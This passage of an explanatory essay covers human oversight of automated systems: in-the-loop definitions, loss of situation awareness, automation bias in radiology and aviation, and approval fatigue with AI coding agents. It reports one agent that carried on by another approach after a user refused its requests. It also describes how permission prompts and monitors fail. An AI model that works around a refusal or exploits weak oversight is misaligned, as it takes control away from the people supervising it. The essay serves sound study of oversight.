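The label in the attention column changes one step earlier, between levels 4 and 5, when the computer starts carrying out the action. Otherwise, the label depends on what the person is doing, which the levels don't describe.

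### Hard cases

Suppose the operator of the approval version has approved 40 sound proposals today, and then approves a proposal to disconnect Line B without reading it. She is in the loop by authority, because the software acted only on her command, and by causal role, because Line B would have stayed connected without her click. She is out of the loop only under the attention definition, because she didn't read the proposal. Baum and Laux say that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", but they deny that rubber-stamping decisions amounts to overseeing them.

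Human Rights Watch says that a weapon with a human on the loop can be effectively out of the loop if the supervision is too limited, but it makes no matching exception for a weapon whose operator approves everything. A manufacturer that only wanted to avoid the out-of-the-loop label would therefore do better with a meaningless approval step than with a weak veto.

A veto window can also be too short to use. Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to notice the announcement, 40 to find the note about Line C, and 20 to decide. She needs 75 seconds and has 60, so she can press the veto button in time but can't first work out whether she should. Under the causal definition she is still on the loop, because she only has to be able to intervene, and a veto made without a good reason is still an intervention. If the window were a fifth of a second, she could not intervene at all and would no longer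 count as a synchronous corrector. The definition doesn't identify how short the window can get before the veto stops being useful. Baum and Laux deal with this separately, by requiring an overseer to be prepared and in a position to intervene. Human Rights Watch's phrase "effectively out-of-the-loop" fits the case better, although someone still has to judge when a window is too short.

The Department of Defense exempts some operator-supervised systems from its special senior review, including systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against time-critical attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption is understandable because an incoming missile leaves little time for human decisions, but this also means the supervisor may have very little opportunity to supervise.

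Baum and Laux describe a car that makes an emergency stop before its driver could react, so she cannot correct the braking as it happens. If she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are or at what distance they trigger, she has anticipatory control. The same car might need her confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route unless she overrides it. She would then be in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, so it makes little sense to ask whether she is in the loop without specifying the decision. The definition based on attention, though, gives her one label for the whole drive. If she is steering and watching the road, she is in the loop even while the car brakes without her.

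Batch approval is hard to classify under Baum and Laux's scheme. Suppose a system prepares 200 decisions overnight and holds them until a supervisor releases them in the morning. Baum and Laux classify decisions "released only after batch review" as synchronous correction with a delay, which would put the supervisor on the loop. But if nothing can take effect until she releases it, their definition should put her in the loop. Their classification works if the batch goes out automatically at nine o'clock unless she removes something. The two arrangements could look the same on screen, so a buyer would have to ask whether the decisions take effect when the supervisor is absent.

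Weapons raise a similar problem, because a single human decision can cover many targets. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the drones decide which tanks belong to the formation the commander chose.

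The last case is the operator on the telephone, who has a veto but has stopped watching. She is on the loop by authority and by causal role. A colleague might instead watch closely, check the proposal and decide to let it go ahead. Neither woman intervenes, so neither makes a causal difference to what the software does, and both get the same causal label. But Baum and Laux point out that the colleague's vigilance still matters, because she would have prevented a faulty action. The operator on the telephone would not have. The two women get different attention labels because only the colleague is watching.

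### A design and a state of mind

"Out of the loop" can therefore describe either a design in which nobody can stop an individual action in time or a person who has lost track of what the machine is doing. Human-factors researchers usually mean the person when they discuss the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a 2026 paper on the misuse of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues draw a related distinction between a control loop, through which people direct a machine, and an information loop, through which they learn what it is doing. They find that Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on poor out-of-the-loop performance mainly concerned the information loop.

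The design doesn't determine how well the operator understands what is happening. An operator who reads each entry in the log version as it appears may understand the grid well, although she can't stop the software. In the approval version she can stop any action, but if she clicks without reading, she doesn't know what she is allowing.

The distinction affects the remedy. If an investigator finds that the operator was "out of the loop" when Line C became overloaded, the grid company might add an approval step. That would help if the operator understood the danger but had no power to act, but if she had the power and wasn't watching, she would approve the extra request without reading it.

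### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that most AI decision systems don't contain a loop, meaning a path that returns to where it started. In the robotic systems that Sheridan described, information flows from the sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the motors, and a supervising human can be part of that circuit. A decision system usually has no such return path. For example, a bank's software may draw on information from many sources to refuse someone a loan. The refusal does not routinely go back to those sources, so a clerk who checks it is a stage on a one-way path.

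They also think the phrase is reassuring because of its everyday meaning. A person whose colleagues keep her "in the loop" receives information but normally doesn't have to act on it, whereas someone who controls a machine has to act. By blurring the two meanings, a supplier can suggest that a person is in control when she may only be receiving messages. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) makes a similar point about military language, arguing that finding a place for ourselves in or on the loop reassures us.

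Bloomberg asked the Pentagon about its revised targeting doctrine, which envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. An official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A reader can't tell from this whether the human starts the action, approves it or only has a chance to stop it, or which decisions count as critical.

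Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. This is good evidence against assuming that adding a human improves decisions, but weaker evidence about safety, because a combination can do worse on average and still prevent a few very harmful mistakes.

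The claim that there is no loop is less convincing for some systems than for others. The switching software changes the flow on the lines, measures the new flow and acts again, which engineers would call a control loop. Even the bank could create a return path by checking which borrowers repaid and adjusting the software, though this path would be incomplete because the bank would never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a real loop when a machine learns from people's feedback, but they note that such loops are not designed for oversight.

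Baum and Laux's causal definition largely avoids this part of the objection. It doesn't need a return path, because it depends only on whether an output would occur without the human. Whatever shape the process has, the clerk at the bank is in the loop if the refusal needs her signature and on the loop if it goes out unless she stops it. This classification is also informative, and an engineer can usually check it by running the system without the human and seeing what it does.

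The definition does much less to prevent false reassurance. A supplier can truthfully say that its product has a human in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense even if the human approves everything unread. Baum and Laux accept that their categories clarify a system's structure and don't guarantee good oversight, but they keep the familiar phrases, which most buyers will understand in the everyday sense. Wilson and colleagues want to study what the people described as being in the loop do, including how often they override the machine. Buyers would learn more from a supplier's override rate than from the label, although a low rate would be ambiguous, because operators also rarely overrule a machine that is nearly always right.

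## How automation erodes situation awareness

Someone who has been relying on automation becomes worse at noticing when it fails and at taking over from it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. For example, a grid operator can have a veto over the switching software and still know too little about the grid to use it well. If the software has relieved every overload by itself all afternoon, she may not know by evening which lines are under strain. After a year of this, she may also have forgotten how to relieve an overload by hand.

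Operators can lose awareness of the current situation in minutes, much faster than they lose skill. The two losses are easy to confuse because both tend to become apparent when the machine fails. An operator who practises switching every week may still not know what the software did fifteen minutes ago.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. The irony is that automating such a plant can make the operator's job harder and their contribution more important.

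The argument starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers automate every task they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whether or not people are good at them. These remaining tasks may include starting up the plant and dealing with abnormal conditions, and the designers may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

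To take over when automatic controls fail, operators need practised manual skills, an understanding of how the plant behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. They get all three from running the plant themselves, but much less from watching a machine run it.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots the other way. Because physical skills deteriorate without use, an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. When she does take over, something is probably already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

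An operator's understanding of the plant fades too. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Most of those people must have retired by now, so a company that still relies on such skills has to teach them deliberately.

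An operator's up-to-date picture consists largely of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. A grid operator doing the switching herself might expect Line A to be full by six and therefore decide to start a generator to the south at half past five. This knowledge takes time to build. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The veto window in the invented control room lasts 60 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because the operator there has been on shift all day, but she has spent that time watching the system rather than controlling it.

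A company might respond by asking the operator only to watch, and to call a supervisor if something looks wrong. Bainbridge thinks this just moves the problem to the supervisor, who will be no better at taking over without practice. Bainbridge also concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if the company automated them because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be trusted.

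Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so "impossible" is too strong for many systems. The operator could never search through all the ways of reconfiguring the grid, but she could easily compare the limit for Line C on her screen with the one in the shift log. She would have to know which number to compare, though, and that requires remembering that a crew was working on Line C and seeing why it matters now. Automation tends to erode this kind of awareness.

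Some operators have noticed the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She describes work without the chance to practise as very boring, even though it carries a lot of responsibility. Such work is less worrying for operators who know they can take over.

### From automation to lost awareness

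Bainbridge's argument explains why automation might leave people poorly prepared, but to prevent this, designers need to know how people lose situation awareness. Researchers usually say that people think more passively, receive different feedback, and tend to check less.

Suppose the operator had to relieve the overload on Line A without the software. She would work out where the power would go if she disconnected Line B, see that most of the extra load would end up on Line C, and look up how much Line C could carry. While looking up that limit, she would probably come across the note about the damage. With the software, the screen already shows that Line C would be at 95 percent of its limit, and she can understand that figure without asking where the limit came from. Bainbridge makes the related point that people react more slowly when following a computer's advice than when they work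 out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in doing the thinking.

Automation changes the feedback operators get by hiding the early signs of trouble. A person steering a car with a slow puncture feels it pull to one side and has to correct it more and more. An automatic system could make the same corrections without anyone in the car feeling them. Bainbridge calls this camouflage, because the controls counteract a fault and it becomes visible only when it is too large for them. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the plane fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

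The switching software could cause the same problem even when all its limits are correct. If it had reconfigured the grid five times during the afternoon to keep every line below its limit, the screen would look the same as on a day when the software had done nothing, and the operator would not realize that it was running out of options.

The third change, reduced checking, can be reasonable. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is wrong and each takes two minutes to check properly. The operator would spend about 33 hours checking for every mistake she found. That is a bad use of her time if a mistake only wastes a little electricity, but it may be a very good use if a mistake can black out a city. Either way, she learns from daily experience that checking almost never finds a mistake. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the resulting habit of following the machine instead of checking.

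Adding an alarm doesn't solve the problem, because people come to rely on the alarm too. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats (movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed) in the wrong position and crashed, killing all but one person on board. Kaber and Endsley write that the crew relied on a warning system that failed, and didn't check for themselves.

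These causes also reinforce each other. An operator who checks the software less learns less about how it behaves, so her trust depends more and more on not having noticed any problems. If the software also masks small problems, she will notice few until a large one occurs.

### Freezing the simulation

Researchers can't observe situation awareness directly, and people are poor judges of their own, since someone who has missed a fact usually doesn't know she missed it. Mistakes are not a much better measure, because an operator who understands nothing may still approve a proposal that happens to be right.

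The best-known alternative is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which interrupts people and questions them. A test of grid operators might go as follows:

1. Researchers work out what an operator needs to know to do the job, and write questions about perception, comprehension and projection.
2. The operator works in a simulator, without knowing when an interruption will come.
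3. At a random moment, the simulation freezes and the screens go blank.
4. She answers several questions from memory. What is the load on Line A? Which line is closest to its limit? If Line B went out of service, which line would overload first?
5. Researchers compare her answers with the true state of the simulated grid at that moment, and then restart the simulation.

With enough freezes and operators, the researchers can compare the share of correct answers across levels of automation for each kind of question.

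The method has limits. Nobody can freeze a real grid, so the evidence comes from simulators. It also tests what people remember, although much of an operator's skill is knowing where to look. An operator who can't recall the limit for Line C, but always opens the shift log before switching anything, would lose a point for a fact she would have found in time. The questions cover only what the researchers thought to ask, and being asked about Line C may lead her to pay more attention to it after the simulation restarts.

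The answer key can also be wrong. If researchers took the limit for Line C from the software's data, they would give full marks to an operator who believed the mistaken display and mark down an operator who had read the shift log. A test of oversight therefore has to include cases in which the display and the simulated world disagree, and researchers have to take the correct answers from the simulated world.

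Even a perfect score on a test of situation awareness wouldn't show that an operator can act effectively on what she knows, so experiments often measure awareness and recovery from failure separately.

### What the experiments found

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 with a navigation task in which people chose among routes with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. Across five levels of automation, people decided alone, received recommendations, had to agree before the system acted, could veto its next action, or had no part in the decision. The last three levels correspond closely to the approval, veto and log versions of the switching software. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

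People who had worked with full automation had lower situation awareness than people who had been deciding for themselves, and they took longer to decide after the automation failed. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, which left people some control. People with full automation still perceived the facts in front of them, but had a poorer comprehension of what those facts meant for the decision.

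Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause of reduced situation awareness. If they are right, a clearer screen will help less than one might hope, because it can give operators more facts, which the participants did not lack.

A second experiment, with a faster task, gave a more complicated result. Kaber and Endsley had 30 university students eliminate coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards its centre. Students earned rewards for boxes they eliminated and lost points for boxes that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The experiment covered all ten levels of Endsley and Kaber's four-function scheme. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped at three random moments and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers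 froze the task and asked questions to measure the student's awareness.

Students let the most boxes reach the centre when they had no automation. Automating the implementation helped most during normal operation but made recovery after a failure worse, as reported earlier for what appears to be the same experiment. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also reports that awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected the option.

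This counts against the rule that more automation always means less awareness. The likely explanation is that a student who doesn't have to choose among fast-moving boxes has more attention left for watching them. Automation gives people less reason to think about the situation, but it may also give them more time to do so. Which effect is larger probably depends on how busy they were to begin with, since someone like a grid operator on a quiet night already has plenty of spare attention.

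Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) tested the separate effects of workload and automation on situation awareness. Chinese and European helmsmen navigated a simulated coastal trading vessel in the Baltic Sea, under high or low workload and with or without an autopilot. High workload and the autopilot each significantly reduced awareness, as measured by the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The two reductions added up, so awareness was lowest when helmsmen had a high workload and used the autopilot. Chinese and European participants did not differ.

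The autopilot therefore reduced the helmsman's awareness even with workload held constant. On a real bridge, an autopilot would also take over some of his work, which might restore part of that awareness, depending on what the company had him do with the free time. If the company used the autopilot as a reason to give him a second job, he could lose awareness to both the autopilot and the added work.

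The ship study found the largest loss in projection, with smaller losses in perception and comprehension. Endsley and Kiris had found the largest loss in comprehension. This difference isn't surprising, since the tasks were very different, and perception was not the largest loss in either study. Checking an overseer's attention by asking her to read back the figures on the screen therefore tests the kind of awareness that automation seems to damage least.

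Both of Endsley's experiments mainly measured how well people recovered when the automation stopped working and they had to take over. This limits what the experiments show about oversight, because automation can also fail without stopping. The switching software keeps making confident proposals when its limit for Line C is out of date, so the operator has to discover the failure before she can recover from it. In the box experiment, failures also came three times in ten minutes, which gave students good reason to stay ready. Neither experiment shows how well people would notice an unannounced error after a year without errors.

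### Whether the trade-off holds in real work

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Christopher Wickens, published a meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of earlier experiments. They used the four stages of automation described earlier and treated a system as more automated if it did more within a stage or took over a later stage. As automation increased, performance improved while the automation worked, and workload tended to fall. But situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. They called this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

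The negative effects were most likely to appear when automation crossed from analysing information to choosing an action. All three versions of the switching software cross that boundary, including the approval version, because the software decides which line to disconnect. GridOptions, which lays out several plans and leaves the operator to choose one, is much closer to the boundary. If the boundary is real, adding an approval step to software that has already chosen does not restore the awareness the operator would have had from choosing herself.

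In the box experiment, by contrast, awareness was higher when the computer selected. The combined result of many experiments deserves more weight than the result of one of them, but this exception suggests that the boundary may not always hold, especially when people are short of time.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern applied outside the laboratory. They examined it in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and did not find the expected trade-off. Such a setting might well differ, because control-room staff have years of training and work in crews, so one person can catch what another has missed. They also have procedures and instruments that don't depend on the automation, whereas a student who is new to the task in a laboratory study has only the screen.

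Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation the study used and to how it assessed situation awareness. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show one half of the trade-off. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and noted that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect.

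The objection about sample size applies to almost any realistic study, because trained crews are scarce and expensive. Suppose researchers compare ten crews using a lot of automation with ten using little, and automation lowers awareness by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. A standard test would detect that effect a little less than one time in five. Such a study would therefore probably find no effect, whether or not automation did any harm.

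The reply weakens the evidence against the trade-off but provides no new evidence that the trade-off holds in control rooms. The laboratory findings are a good reason to expect some loss of awareness, but a grid company can't use them to estimate how large the loss would be among its own operators. If training and teamwork protect operators from this loss, a company that cuts training or leaves one person on the night shift can't rely on results from fully staffed crews.

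### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to have people do the work by hand some of the time. Bainbridge suggests a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Such practice preserves skill but does less to keep operators aware of what the software is currently doing.

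Awareness depends more on the design of the automation. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, and that they monitor the process for unusual movements so that their own corrections don't hide a fault. The switching software could report the load on each line, how many times it had intervened that day and how many options it had left. If an operator has to monitor the details of its decisions, the software should make them by a method and at a speed she can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. A grid company would then have to accept somewhat worse switching so that its staff could check it.

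Companies could also plant errors to keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Distrust can add to an operator's work. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer's.

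If a process can fail within seconds and without warning, even an operator with perfect awareness can't respond in time. Bainbridge argues that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that the process should not be built.

Written procedures are a popular remedy but weak on their own, because they can't cover every possibility. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea of irony to the whole discipline, arguing that its main approaches (training, procedures, design and automation) can also increase the problems they are meant to reduce.

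Companies are more likely to cut training than other remedies, because the need for it is hardest to see when the automation works well. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A grid company that buys switching software to save its operators' time would have to spend some of that time on practice, paying them to do by hand what the software does faster.

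## Awareness when a human must approve each action

In the approval version of the switching software, Line B stays connected until the operator approves disconnecting it. This guarantees that a person acts before the software does, but not that she knows what she is approving. She sees the software's proposal before she has worked out her own answer, so she has less reason to look for evidence against it. She also has to hurry if proposals arrive quickly.

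### Starting from the machine's answer

The operator asks whether anything is wrong with the proposal to disconnect Line B, rather than how to take load off Line A. The first question is easier, but everything on the screen supports the proposal. The only evidence against it is in the shift log, which she would need a reason to open.

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this effect as anchoring bias. Automation bias is broader, because it includes relying on a machine's advice and also assuming that nothing is wrong when the machine gives no warning. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

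Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person does what the machine recommends even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

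An approval gate can prevent only errors of commission, because the operator can reject only what the software proposes. If the software has the wrong limit for Line C and the line becomes overloaded on its own, the software proposes nothing. The operator may then be less likely to notice the overload than if she had no software, because she can take the lack of a proposal as a sign that nothing is wrong.

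### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Some of the clearest evidence on commission errors comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

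| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and made the final decision, so they were all in the loop. Even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong.

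The comparison probably overstates the harm of wrong advice, because the baseline is correct advice rather than no advice. If a radiologist would have rated 65 percent of the mammograms correctly by herself, part of the gap comes from the help she got from good suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. But a lower error rate might not help, because radiologists would get a longer run of good advice before the first mistake and so have more reason to stop checking.

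In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, but 30 readings per group is a small sample.

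Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. This suggests that people treat the absence of a prompt as evidence that nothing is there. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures don't estimate performance in an ordinary clinic.

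The problem also occurs with human advice. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A grid company might therefore see much the same errors if it replaced the software with a colleague who sent proposals for approval.

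Teaching people about the problem is not enough to prevent it. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

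AI can mislead radiologists in some cases and still help them find more cancers overall. The largest trial in Sánchez's review randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

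The results were less encouraging for harder diagnoses. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. This fits the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

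Sánchez suggests that people may benefit from AI when its output is easy to check, but the trials did not test this explanation. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The switching proposal falls between these cases because an operator can compare two figures for Line C in seconds, but only if they already suspect that the figures differ.

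### Four hundred proposals a shift

Suppose the operator receives 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If she does nothing else, she has 72 seconds for each. In the earlier example, she needed 75 seconds to notice an announcement, find the note about Line C and decide. Giving every proposal that much attention would take eight hours and 20 minutes, so she has to skip some checks even if she is conscientious.

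If an approver reviews 400 proposals per shift and one in 200 is wrong, she sees two wrong ones per shift on average. If she catches 60 percent of them, an average of 0.8 errors pass per shift (2 × 0.4). Assuming the errors are independent, at least one gets through in about 55 percent of shifts. Her review still helps, because without it an average of two errors per shift would take effect.

The catch rate is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because she receives a wrong proposal only about once every four hours. If haste or habit cuts her catch rate to 30 percent, she approves 1.4 wrong proposals per shift instead of 0.8.

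Her managers would struggle to tell from her approval rate whether she catches 60 percent of the errors or 30 percent. If she never refuses a sound proposal, she approves 99.7 percent of proposals in the first case and 99.85 percent in the second. To measure her catch rate, the company would need to know which proposals were wrong, for instance by planting some wrong ones itself.

### Approving what an AI agent does

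Software developers who use AI agents now face a similar stream of requests. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent may edit files, run commands and install software, and many ask the user's permission as they work. Users who answer these requests all day can develop approval fatigue, meaning that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

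Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts according to the company's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the operator's approval rate, these figures are ambiguous because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this ambiguity. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

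Fatigue could explain the fall during a session, but not the low starting point. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have guessed this. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default for most of its individual and team customers. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The experiment is good evidence that a person can approve an obviously dangerous command, but weak evidence of how often a professional would do so on a system she is responsible for.

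In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the automated check missed 17 percent. Anthropic itself wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would presumably include a power grid.

Some users turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

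Approvers lack awareness partly because the prompts leave out relevant information. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script, for example, also approves whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays, such as a side-by-side comparison of changes, accompany the rarest kinds of approval. For everyday approvals of single commands, users typically see one line of raw text. The switching proposal similarly shows that Line C will be at 95 percent of its limit but not how old the limit is.

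Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. When a person approves each action separately, she may have to recognise and refuse the same idea repeatedly.

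### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, think that these arrangements make people progressively worse at supervising, or that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, which produces information faster than she can review it. She therefore takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Her skills also weaken because the agent does the work that would have maintained them.

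The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions and may count an approval as a sign of success. But tired users approve more readily when a proposal is confident and easy to skim, so training on their approvals could strengthen both traits and make careful review even harder. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper argues a position and reports no new experiment.

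One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the agent is still working. That is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

Their slogan also combines two kinds of decline that need different evidence. Approval fatigue can set in within a session, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's testers, and may pass after a night's sleep. Loss of skill would take months and would come from no longer doing the work, rather than from overseeing it.

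The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and looked only at procedures done without it. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

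The study could not rule out other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI. After it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from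 their starting rate, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a small loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, which is below that range, although the two studies counted different things. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in some procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and habits of relying on AI may fade once it is gone.

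Both groups of doctors still handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves. An operator who only approves switching proposals does much less of the original task, so she could lose more skill than the doctors did. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether she would.

### What might make approval more careful

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators record their own judgement before seeing the system's proposal, to prevent anchoring. However, they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Sánchez describes a similar habit for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses before consulting the AI, but says that nobody has shown that it improves patient outcomes.

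The drawbacks would be serious in the control room, because the company bought the software to search combinations the operator can't search herself. In a less demanding version, she would list the lines with unusual limits at the start of the shift and after each new log entry. That would take a few minutes a day and might well help her remember Line C when the proposal appears.

A company could instead ask for fewer but more important approvals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of individual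 permission requests. However, they may reject many of those plans as a matter of taste rather than because they have spotted a danger.

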